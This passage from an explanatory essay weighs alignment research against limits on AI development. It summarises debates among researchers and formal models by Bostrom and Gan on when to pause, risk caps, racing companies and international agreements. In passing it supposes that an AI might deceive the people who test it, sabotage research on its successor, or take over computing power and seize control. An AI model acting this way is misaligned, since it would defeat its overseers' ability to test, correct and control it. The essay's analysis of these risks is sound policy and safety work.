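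Grace stressed that she had invented the numbers and that extinction would be a loss of far more than ten units. If the loss is a thousand units and the danger exceeds about 1 per cent, abstaining is the best response to a rival who abstains. But the upper threshold stays at 90 per cent, because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger once the first has started. That assumption favours racing, since in practice a second competitor would probably leave both with less time for safety. So the game gives much stronger support to agreements between rivals who can observe each other than to abstaining alone.

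She had a different argument for one side acting alone, based on a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. Suppose your rival spends nothing on safety, and unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. If you spend everything on safety, you will certainly lose the race, but your rival gets half the benefit of your safety work. In the model, this is still your best choice, because having your rival win with half of full safety is better than your chance of winning with none. Many people would say you should race instead. The result depends on the rival using the research, which one of the friends she argued with doubted.

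Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted to having little evidence. Irving told 80,000 Hours that fewer than ten people would have to agree, including company chief executives, potentially some people in China, and the leaders of a couple of countries. He thinks that if one company slowed down alone, the rest might come much closer to an agreement. He says none of the chief executives wants to hear this, and that their preference for acting together has some merit but is also convenient for them. A short list makes negotiation easier to organise, but everyone on it answers to investors, voters or a ruling party, so getting ten people to agree could require many more to change their minds.

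An imperfect limit could still be useful. Irving expects some developers to slow down more than others even with monitoring, audits and inspections, and thinks everyone would have to accept this. Progress would continue during a slowdown, perhaps fast enough to reach superintelligence before long. Grace is not worried about ignorant regulators, since badly designed rules slow things down all the time and obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than running it well. This argument works if delay is the only aim, but regulators who want to slow capabilities without slowing alignment research need to understand both.

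### Early research or a late pause

If AI companies can delay only for a limited time, they have to choose when to do it. A company with a one-year lead, for example, could slow down now or wait until its systems are nearly dangerous, when researchers can learn more from them. Besides this main argument for a late pause, Grace reported two related ones. Rapid progress now may be smoother, with fewer sudden jumps that give one developer a decisive lead. It may also use up easy gains, so that progress slows later, when more time would be most valuable. She thought these considerations could go either way and knew of no decisive analysis. Economists and others have since built formal models of the timing.

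Ngo gave a reason to doubt that theory alone would be enough. A reader asked whether he would oppose a worldwide ban on AI experiments until most veteran alignment scholars agreed on a safe plan, even if that took decades. He said he would, and compared the ban to asking medieval theologians to work out the correct theory of physics without doing experiments. Nora Belrose, another critic of a pause, feared that alignment research would enter a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because nobody could test them. Both objections apply to a ban on experiments or a long freeze. A slowdown, or a pause that let researchers study existing models, would avoid much of the problem.

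The dispute is partly about what "pause" means. In a comment on Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic accused her of attacking a temporary measure by a few countries. He wrote that supporters wanted a stop-gap to make room for stronger international regulation, which she also favoured. Belrose replied that she could not see the difference. In practice, a stop-gap succeeds only if negotiators finish a lasting agreement before it expires, whereas a temporary pause for research works only if researchers learn enough.

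A late pause depends on a clear "human-level" stage that lasts long enough for somebody to notice it and act. MIRI's statement *The Problem* gives reasons to doubt that there will be one. Human brains grew slowly in part because the birth canal could widen only so far, whereas a developer can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI therefore doubts that AI will stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. It also expects systems to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there may be no clear point at which to stop.

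Irving rejects the search for the best moment to slow down. When 80,000 Hours asked him about timing, he said "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably give a date in the past. He thinks superintelligence is too close to allow for much error. If it is two years away, choosing a date one year too late uses up half the remaining time, and negotiations could easily take longer than that.

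But he also sees a use for a short pause at the last minute. Some safe training methods may be two to ten times slower than unsafe ones, which is too slow for a company in an all-out race. A few months of coordination could give it time to use them and to move staff and chips from capabilities to safety. Irving thinks governments should try three things and see how far they get: preparing for a temporary pause, pursuing a treaty for a longer one, and building defences against biological and cyber attacks, which they can do without anyone's agreement.

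He also disagrees that researchers can learn about dangerous systems only by coming close to building them. They can design small experiments around a problem they expect to appear later, or describe a superintelligent system mathematically and ask which training methods would succeed in theory. Resolution plans to do both. Its programme includes agent foundations, the subject MIRI's leaders lost hope in. Irving hopes that AI will speed up the theoretical work, because computers can check proofs. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that any current method would work at scale. If this kind of research succeeds, early work becomes more valuable and the case for hurrying towards dangerous systems weakens.

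Supporters of a late pause tend to assume that the total possible delay is fixed, so slowing down now leaves less for later. This is about right for a company with a fixed lead over its rivals, but it may be wrong for governments. Grace noted that one year of delay may make further delay possible, since public opinion can change very quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the Covid pandemic, and relations between countries change too. A failed or unpopular slowdown could instead reduce support for the next one.

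### The harm that each kind of work can do

Alignment research can bring dangerous AI closer when its results also improve capabilities. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture argues that markets already reward advances in capabilities far more than advances in alignment, so people put much more effort into finding arguments for capability work. Conjecture therefore wants a higher standard of proof for claims that capability work is necessary for alignment, and says the case should be overwhelming.

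Ngo thinks that a rule of this kind would stop alignment research. If safety researchers had to show that their work had no effect on capabilities, he wrote, they would never get anything done, just as renewable energy researchers would get nothing done if they could not emit any carbon. He accepts that an individual can use the distinction between alignment and capabilities to choose a project, but considers it too weak to organise society around. Even safety researchers disagree about which work belongs on which side, and the same people often do both. He expected a political movement built on the distinction to produce counterproductive advocacy and corrupt institutions.

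Both arguments have force, Conjecture's for individual researchers and Ngo's for governments. A researcher with two equally promising projects can choose the one that does less for capabilities. A government that wrote the same preference into law would need officials to classify thousands of experiments whose effects nobody could predict. Ngo's objection is much less of a problem for rules about things inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips or the size of a training run, because those measurements don't depend on what the researcher intended. It does apply to the exemptions for safety research that supporters of limits often want to add to such rules.

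In a reply to Grace's essay, Shah gave two reasons to think that limits could do harm. One was that he expected them to fall most heavily on careful developers. If the public demanded restrictions on companies that aim for AI as capable as people, the rules would bind the companies that openly state that goal and employ safety teams. A company that dismissed the danger could avoid the rules by claiming to build powerful tools. This is a better argument for writing a limit carefully than for having none, because a limit based on computing power would cover both kinds of company.

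His other reason was *overhang*, the gap between what developers could build with existing resources and what they have built. Suppose a rule holds back the training of new models for five years while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. When the rule ends or somebody breaks it, a developer could make several years of progress in one leap. Society would have no time to adapt to the stages in between, and there would be more computing power for a misaligned system to take over. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a related point about systems built on language models to act on their own. He argued that if these systems are weak only because few people have invested in them, the neglected improvements are "dry tinder" and will be made quickly once investment arrives.

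The argument depends on hardware improving at much the same rate during a pause. Its critics answer that the AI boom is now a main reason for building chip factories and for restarting nuclear power plants to supply data centres. A pause would reduce that demand, so fewer chips would exist when it ended than if development had continued. The overhang would be smaller but would not disappear, since existing chips would remain and algorithms could still improve. The remaining danger depends on the design of the limit. Limiting chip production as well as training would leave less unused hardware, while a cap on the cost of training runs could push researchers towards more efficient algorithms. One of Grace's readers guessed, with little confidence, that a cap of $10 million would bring human-level AI slightly sooner for that reason.

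Byrnes predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail and provoke a backlash, with AI researchers coming to see alignment researchers as enemies, morons or Luddites. Grace thought people were wrong to describe such a campaign as a betrayal of friends in the industry. She argued that asking for caution is cooperative, because many AI researchers take the danger seriously and none of them wants to destroy the world, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else. She conceded that the industry might still punish the people who asked, but argued that they need not come from the AI safety community, since everyone has a stake in the outcome.

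The employees' statement of July 2026 counts against this prediction. But by then the employees had their own reasons for alarm, and they did not ask for a ban, so their statement does not prove that a harsher campaign would be harmless.

Ngo worried more about what campaigning would do to the movement, and described two ways it could develop. In one, AI safety becomes the community that understands the latest models best. Its ideas attract talented researchers, people build demonstrations for fun, and when the public demands regulation, there are enough competent people to write it and run the institutions. In the other, the movement resembles environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away experts, some members exaggerate the dangers of existing models, and the resulting rules are messy and full of loopholes. Safety campaigners would also block valuable alignment research because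 it might help companies, just as some environmentalists block nuclear energy.

Ngo admitted that both were caricatures. One reader reversed them, arguing that a community of enthusiasts might make steady but insufficient progress while attracting more talent to capability work, whereas a broad movement might win legislation and international cooperation, just as environmentalists helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo replied that money speeds up alignment research less than it speeds up renewable energy, because progress is harder to measure and the goal keeps changing. His employer had an interest in the matter, and he disclosed this conflict prominently after a reader suggested doing so. But he also said that he would like AI development to go more slowly and that advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. He advised campaigning in ways that would not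 make the field hostile to technical research.

An admirer of Grace's essay had another concern about coalitions, which was that many arguments that win support for slowing AI, such as those about jobs or copyright, would also justify opposing much other technology. A campaign that relied on them could produce rules that protect artists and office workers but do nothing about loss of control over AI.

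### Who is suited to which work

The last of Shah's three reasons in his reply to Grace was more personal. His resources were limited, and he thought they were better spent on a plan to use good alignment techniques than on a plan to avoid building human-level AI. He said this was specific to him, so he was not ranking the two plans for society as a whole. Other readers turned his reason into a general rule. If doubling the speed of safety research costs less than halving the speed of capability research, a movement with little money should speed up safety research, which also makes fewer powerful enemies. The rule is sound, but nobody in the exchange estimated either cost.

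Irving has applied similar reasoning to his own career and reached different answers at different times. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, he said that even companies that wanted to put safety ahead of economic pressure could not easily do so. After eight years in industry, during which capabilities advanced much faster than alignment, he concluded that he needed to work on coordination instead. In *Why I joined AISI*, he called coordination important and under-resourced but still considered technical work critical. He then left the institute for family reasons and returned to alignment research. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that his reasons for joining still held, so his return to research does not show that he changed his mind about limits.

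Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments, although it would probably be bad if all of them did. His reason is that the companies already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government or a nonprofit. People tend to resist because they see themselves as the only person pursuing a particular research agenda. He suggested that they think of themselves instead as safety researchers with broad knowledge, whose employer would partly fill the gap if they left. In government they would work close to national security officials and policy writers. They would also have better access abroad, because governments sometimes listen only to other governments. He added that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior staff than senior researchers.

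A critic could reply that companies control the models and that safety researchers who work there can influence how the models are built. Grace was sceptical because, if the usual argument for AI risk is right, the good intentions of the people who switch on a dangerous system will make little difference. Even so, she placed a high value on being present. Irving's argument is easier to test because it depends on how many safety researchers work in each place and how much one more would achieve there.

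### Which answers lead to which position

A pair of answers is usually enough to produce each of the five positions.

| Position | Pair of answers that supports it |
|---|---|
| Alignment first | Researchers have a fair chance of finishing in time, and nobody can enforce limits that matter |
| Limits first | Researchers will not finish in time, and governments might still agree to stop |
| Both in parallel | Researchers can finish only if they get more time, and limits can provide some of it |
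| Limits at a warning sign | Researchers may finish without limits, and governments can act quickly once the evidence appears |
| Fast development, then a late pause | Research is most useful near dangerous systems, and developers can stop there but not for long |

Irving fits best with those who want alignment research and limits in parallel, although he thinks the slowdown is overdue. Someone who expects both to fail, as MIRI's leaders nearly did after 2020, doesn't fit naturally in the table and can only choose the less hopeless option. The table therefore shows how likely people think each is to succeed relative to the other, and two people who both call an agreement unlikely may still rank it differently because they disagree about alignment.

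The other two questions mostly change how people carry out a position, while personal skills determine who does the work. A supporter of alignment research who fears spillover will choose different projects from one who does not, and a supporter of limits who fears an overhang will want to restrict chips as well as training.

Most of these disagreements are about facts: whether good behaviour generalises, whether rivals would honour an agreement, and how much hardware would pile up during a pause. These questions have answers, though some may come too late to be useful. Disputes about the burden of proof are only partly factual. Conjecture puts the burden on whoever advances capabilities, while others put it on whoever would hold back technology, because technology has done so much for humanity. Choosing between them requires a factual judgement about how often past warnings were right and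 a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Grace observed that delaying safe AI would be fine for future generations, but people alive now could die without new medicine that it might have provided. Suppose that a ten-year delay reduced the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. For the eight billion people alive today, that would save 400 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, so if AI could have prevented all those deaths from the start, the delay would lead to 600 million deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today might therefore oppose a delay that someone who also counts future generations would almost certainly support. In reality, new medicine would arrive more slowly and save fewer people than this example assumes, and Grace thinks that narrower AI systems could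 provide much of it during a delay anyway.

People also disagree about who should control the future. In one conversation that Grace reconstructs, a friend would accept a high risk of extinction to stop a rival country from permanently imposing its values. Grace expects any group of humans with a well-aligned superintelligence to have a similar chance of creating a good world. Better evidence about foreign governments could narrow this disagreement, but it could not settle how much extra risk of extinction is worth taking for one's own side to win.

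## Formal models of when to slow down and when to do safety research

Disputes about when to slow down depend on quantities that people usually leave vague, such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger, how much danger each month of waiting adds, and how much future generations count. Building a formal model requires stating them explicitly. The results are only as good as the assumptions, but a reader can change one assumption and recalculate to see whether the conclusion still holds. Two sets of models from 2026 seem to give different answers about whether a pause should come early or late, mostly because their assumptions about safety research differ.

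### A model for people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only the interests of people already alive. This is unusual for him, since much of his earlier work was about the vast number of people who might live in the future. He leaves future generations to a later paper, along with "arcane" matters such as infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds.

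He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once in surgery but will eventually die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. So a world without superintelligence is also dangerous for people alive today.

In the simplest case, the world either launches superintelligence now or never does. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching now would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. The threshold is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added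 only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The next version allows waiting. People die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year until the launch, while safety research lowers the risk of the launch by a fixed percentage each year. The best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table applies the formula to two starting risks.

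| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, 20% starting risk | Best wait, 50% starting risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | Unchanged |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

Bostrom's model recommends the longest waits when safety research is moderately productive. A short wait is enough if research is very productive, and if it is very unproductive, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. MIRI's leaders think alignment research is making little progress, but they conclude that the world should wait much longer. One reason for the difference is that they consider the danger close to certain, and Bostrom's model also recommends never launching if the risk is extreme and safety research barely reduces it. Another is that a long wait looks much better to someone who also counts future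 generations.

Other changes shift the launch date but keep the same pattern. Caring less about the distant future favours a later launch, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. A better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier date, though only up to a point. Risk aversion favours a later one. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so it is reasonable to value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth.

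### Fast development and then a short pause

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Before anyone has a system capable enough to launch, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He assumes that progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, slower for several years and very slow after that.

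Under these assumptions, a pause of months or a few years after the system exists is often best. In some scenarios, speeding up development beforehand is also worthwhile because it brings the period of rapid safety progress sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His analysis is the most detailed case for the fifth position, fast development followed by a late pause.

The result depends on the burst, which Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect, but he does not measure its size. If researchers can learn much of what they need from small experiments on today's models, as Irving hopes, there is less reason to hurry. The burst could also be smaller than Bostrom assumes if a capable system deceives the people who test it.

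He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Such tests usually catch a system with a 95 per cent risk, but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. With tests, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule: launch soon if the system keeps passing, and keep working if it fails. This rule resembles a conditional commitment, and it is useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a failed test.

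Bostrom does not endorse any policy, partly because a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where it would get less outside scrutiny. A temporary pause might also become permanent if each new group of decision makers were healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, even as older and sicker people died.

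He finds a pause in which a leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions relatively attractive, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any company's lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and it would carry more risk of bureaucracy and misuse of power. He thinks a strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. He sees more promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

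### Objections to what Bostrom counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction of his analysis to people alive today a "deniability clause". He expects Bostrom to answer critics by saying that the conclusions merely follow from one moral view, and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish that analysis first. Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

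Critics made similar points in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper. One wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Another argued that the moral assumption settles the answer before the calculation starts, because if only the lifespans of living people count, and only AI can extend them much, gambling everything on AI follows almost automatically. A third worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever.

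Bostrom replied to several of these critics. He said that he did not accept the view as a complete moral theory but thought it might be part of a better one, and that philosophers routinely work out what a position implies without endorsing it. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than about all possible future people. A critic answered that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste. In the paper, Bostrom had already considered concern for children, which favours delay, but thought that concern for elderly parents roughly cancels it out. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer for superintelligence.

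These replies are a good defence of building the model but a weaker defence of using it to set policy. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that even a very long delay can be right if it lowers existential risk and future generations count, so the choice of whom to count can reverse the conclusion. Changing the numbers would not answer the objection about consent, because someone could accept every figure in the model and still deny that a company has the right to take the risk for everyone else.

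### The AI Futures Project's four options

Gan's models cover a shorter period than Bostrom's and take most of their inputs from the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals. The group listed four ways to pace AI development in the United States.

1. A temporary pause. Companies would stop improving their most capable models.
2. Compute shares. This is the rule that reserves most compute for customers and published safety research.
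3. A lag. Companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
4. A risk cap. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government would keep it below a limit such as 1 per cent a month.

The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the hardest, choosing either the compute shares or the lag but not both. It sees the pause as a stopgap. The lag would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest, and would delay when an AI system could sabotage research on its successor.

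The group thinks a well-run risk cap would be best because it rewards safety rather than slowness. A company could go faster if it had good evidence that doing so was safe, or use a less efficient but safer method to stay under the cap. But the cap depends on subjective estimates. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The example limit is also very high by ordinary standards. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

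The group illustrates how a cap might work with numbers chosen "for the sake of example". In this example, AI developed at full speed goes from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. A risk cap lowers that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. Gan builds on these figures.

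### Gan's worked example

Gan models those 18 months and supposes that a government makes two promises. A *risk ceiling* limits the risk of catastrophe in any month, and a *deadline* limits the delay to twelve months at every stage of progress. The deadline is twelve months because a foreign rival would need about that long to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Can a government keep both promises if it doesn't know how productive safety research is?

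In the model, a company's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. Capability research produces stronger AI models, which speed up further research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI model.

The danger has two parts. One accrues every month that a model of a given capability exists, because it keeps having opportunities to act against its developers. The other accrues with each step up in capability, because nobody fully knows how a stronger model will behave. The monthly hazard is

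hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger per month, k is the danger per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower development takes the same steps over more months, so it adds to the first kind of danger and leaves the second unchanged. To lower the total risk, it usually has to give S enough time to grow.

Gan tests the two promises with four calculations.

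1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within about eight days. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
2. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to remove a factor of 57.
3. Gan's *fitted productivity*, derived from the AI Futures Project's example, implies that a month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Using all compute for safety would be twenty times the usual amount, but because of diminishing returns knowledge would grow only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and all of them at least 17.2 months.
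4. The company has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so safety research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value.

A schedule needs at least that level to meet both commitments, but exceeding it doesn't guarantee success. The calculation assumes that all compute goes to safety for 30 months, which leaves none for building the final model.

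A more realistic plan starts with a year in which the company does only safety research. By the end of that year its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original path of development with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50 per cent and put the rest into safety research. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At the fitted productivity, it lowers the total risk of catastrophe to 2 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. At 0.69 of the fitted value, the risk under the plan is 8 per cent. Gan does not know whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

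This level of safety would require giving customers no service for 30 months. They would lose all of the service's value over two years but only 13 per cent over five, because the service would be worth far more once the final model arrived. Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss. A government that could rule out productivity below the fitted value could choose 7.5 months of pure safety research, then leave 39 per cent of compute for customers. Customers would then lose about half of the two-year value and 4.1 per cent of the five-year value, and the total risk would be 8 per cent.

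Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling whatever the company does, which is implausible for a company with no paying customers. Critics of the overhang argument point out that chip makers and investors might also expand more slowly during a pause. Development would then need a larger share of compute in the second half of the plan, leaving less for safety.

The calculation also shows that a monthly limit can allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would add up to 77 per cent, slightly more than at full speed. The plans have a much lower total risk because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would control it more directly.

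### How much depends on the inputs

Safety productivity is still unknown, and a donor would need to know it to compare safety research with work on limits. Gan inferred a value from the AI Futures Project's example by treating the risk cap as a twelve-month pause that lowered the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If the group had guessed 60 per cent instead of 40, the same method would have given only about two-fifths of that value, and no schedule could have kept both promises at the same ceiling.

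The 75 per cent is also a judgement, and others put the risk much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan assumes that the government lowers the ceiling in proportion to the total risk, so a lower total risk leaves the 0.57 unchanged. If the ceiling stayed the same, a lower total risk would be easier to bring under it.

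Gan has extended the model in three companion papers. All four papers are recent, and Gan is their only author. He used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and code, and says he checked the output. The papers share one model of AI progress and many inputs, so their agreement does not independently confirm their results. They are more useful for comparing policies under one set of assumptions than for estimating the danger.

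### Whether the pause should come early or late

Under Gan's main assumptions, an early pause is best. If a company pauses for twelve months as soon as AI can fully automate coding, and moves its capability compute into safety research, the total risk falls from 75 to 15 per cent. (Amodei's essay on pacing suggested this use of the extra time.) No later pause does better, because what researchers learn early protects against every later model, whereas during a late pause the dangerous model already exists. If safety research kept only its usual share of compute, a pause that began after about month 16 would raise the risk.

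Supporters of a late pause can object that researchers learn more from stronger models, and that lessons from weaker models may not apply later. Gan tests both possibilities. In the table, safety research either stays equally productive or becomes three times as productive by the end, and either all or only half of the early knowledge remains useful.

| Productivity at the end | Early knowledge that remains useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
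|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A substantially later pause is best only when both possibilities hold, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points more than an immediate pause. Losing half of the early knowledge matters far more than choosing the wrong month, so it is important to learn whether methods developed on today's models still work on stronger ones.

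A monthly ceiling can also rule out the start date with the lowest total risk. Under the assumptions in the last row and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, a twelve-month pause stays within the ceiling only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause gives too little protection to the final models, and a later one starts after the company has exceeded the ceiling.

Gan's results are less at odds with Bostrom's than they seem. Gan's model starts once AI can fully automate coding, so it doesn't cover slowing down before then, and even its earliest pause would seem late to someone who wants to stop today. Bostrom also assumes a burst of safety progress that could be much larger than a tripling. If he is right about its size, waiting for it could be worth more than it is in Gan's table.

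Gan also considers the worst case for delay, in which safety research achieves nothing. The compute shares would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. A lag on the models used for research would raise the risk by 16.8 points, because the lag slows development most near the end.

A twelve-month pause at the start would instead lower the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody had learned anything during it. The company would have more compute when it resumed, so it would pass through the most dangerous stages faster. Critics of a pause fear this overhang, but here it reduces the danger. The result depends on the assumption that a step in capability is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. If faster steps are disproportionately dangerous, a pause could increase the risk, as the critics say.

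### Who should give up compute for safety

Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a government that caps customers' loss of service, at about two months' worth in the main example. If customers give up the compute and the company does most of the extra safety research early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, it falls to 14 per cent. Capability research does not slow down in either case.

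This is the best result in Gan's papers for people who put alignment research first, because safety research helps a lot without any delay, but it still leaves about half the danger. In Gan's first paper, a year's pause leaves 15 per cent if the company moves its capability compute into safety. It leaves 40 per cent if safety research stays at its usual level, though Gan got that figure by treating the AI Futures Project's risk cap as such a pause. The comparison is rough because customers lose different amounts under these policies, but in the model, combining delay with more safety research does better than either alone.

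Taking compute for safety research from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research would free up when it ends. If customers can use all of that compute at once, the delay hurts them a lot, and the compute for safety research should come from their share. If they can't, some should come from capability research too. The choice hardly matters in the main example, where the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did less than one point better. It matters more when capability research already uses most of the compute. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading company, which spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on something other than serving paying customers. Such a company would lose less by cutting capability research than by cutting customers' compute.

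The economist Charles Jones's 2016 model covers a broader version of this problem, in which a whole society chooses how much to spend on safety. The model assumes that extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, while extra years of life do not, so a richer society may want to move research from growth to safety. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about timing within a company, finding that it should do more of its safety research early. In Gan's model, the danger ends after a short period, and knowledge gained at the start provides protection throughout that period.

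Jones's 2024 model is closer to Bostrom's. It calculates how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Jones has since examined how much society should spend on reducing AI risk, and asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

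### Rival companies

A plan that is best for the industry may be bad for each company in it. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) holds each company's safety effort fixed and lets companies choose how much compute to use to get ahead. A catastrophe caused by one company destroys them all, but a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

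| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the safety benefit is about 33 times as large as the industry as a whole would require. The company bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and the delay may let a rival win the race. One company's restraint therefore achieves much less than a common rule, because the other companies slow down only part of the way and most of the danger remains.

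Safety requirements alone also reduce risk less than they seem to. If a government required every company to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, companies would respond by moving compute from customers to capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would fall only to 54 per cent. On the same reasoning, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 not to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

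The 69-month result is not a realistic target. It requires compute to keep doubling every six months for almost six years, a nearly 3,000-fold increase, while no foreign rival catches up. If the delay is limited to a more plausible twelve months, a common rule lowers the risk only to 47 per cent, because safety research stays at 5 per cent of compute. The model also does not prove that competition causes today's speed, since Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three companies would spend 50 per cent of their compute on capability research.

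### Agreements between countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how long a leading country can pause before a foreign rival catches up. In the model, the rival starts six months behind and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, fewer new ideas spread as the gap closes, so the rival needs twelve months to catch up rather than six. The leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead suggests, but not indefinitely.

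An agreement to pause has to give each country enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. That time shrinks even when both comply, because compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that decides to cheat needs less time to match the most advanced AI built before it. After two years, the country that was behind would need less than six months to catch up, instead of twelve. The countries then have to monitor each other more closely, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of the agreement for one of them.

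In Gan's main example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out safety research that the other can verify, it can last 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These durations depend on assumed monitoring costs and assumed benefits for each country, so the exact figures are less informative than their order. The results show how safety research could help sustain a limit as well as benefit from the time it provides.

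The AI Futures Project's international plan would pause development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, almost twice as long as any of these examples allows. To pause for that long, the two countries would need much cheaper monitoring, faster ways to respond, or more valuable cooperation on safety. They could also limit the production of new chips, since the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing.

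## What surveys and interviews of researchers show

Gan took his lower estimates of the risk partly from surveys of AI researchers. Surveys can show how many researchers hold each view and whether the people who worry about AI agree on a remedy, but they can't establish whether Gan's lower estimates are right.

### Two clusters of belief

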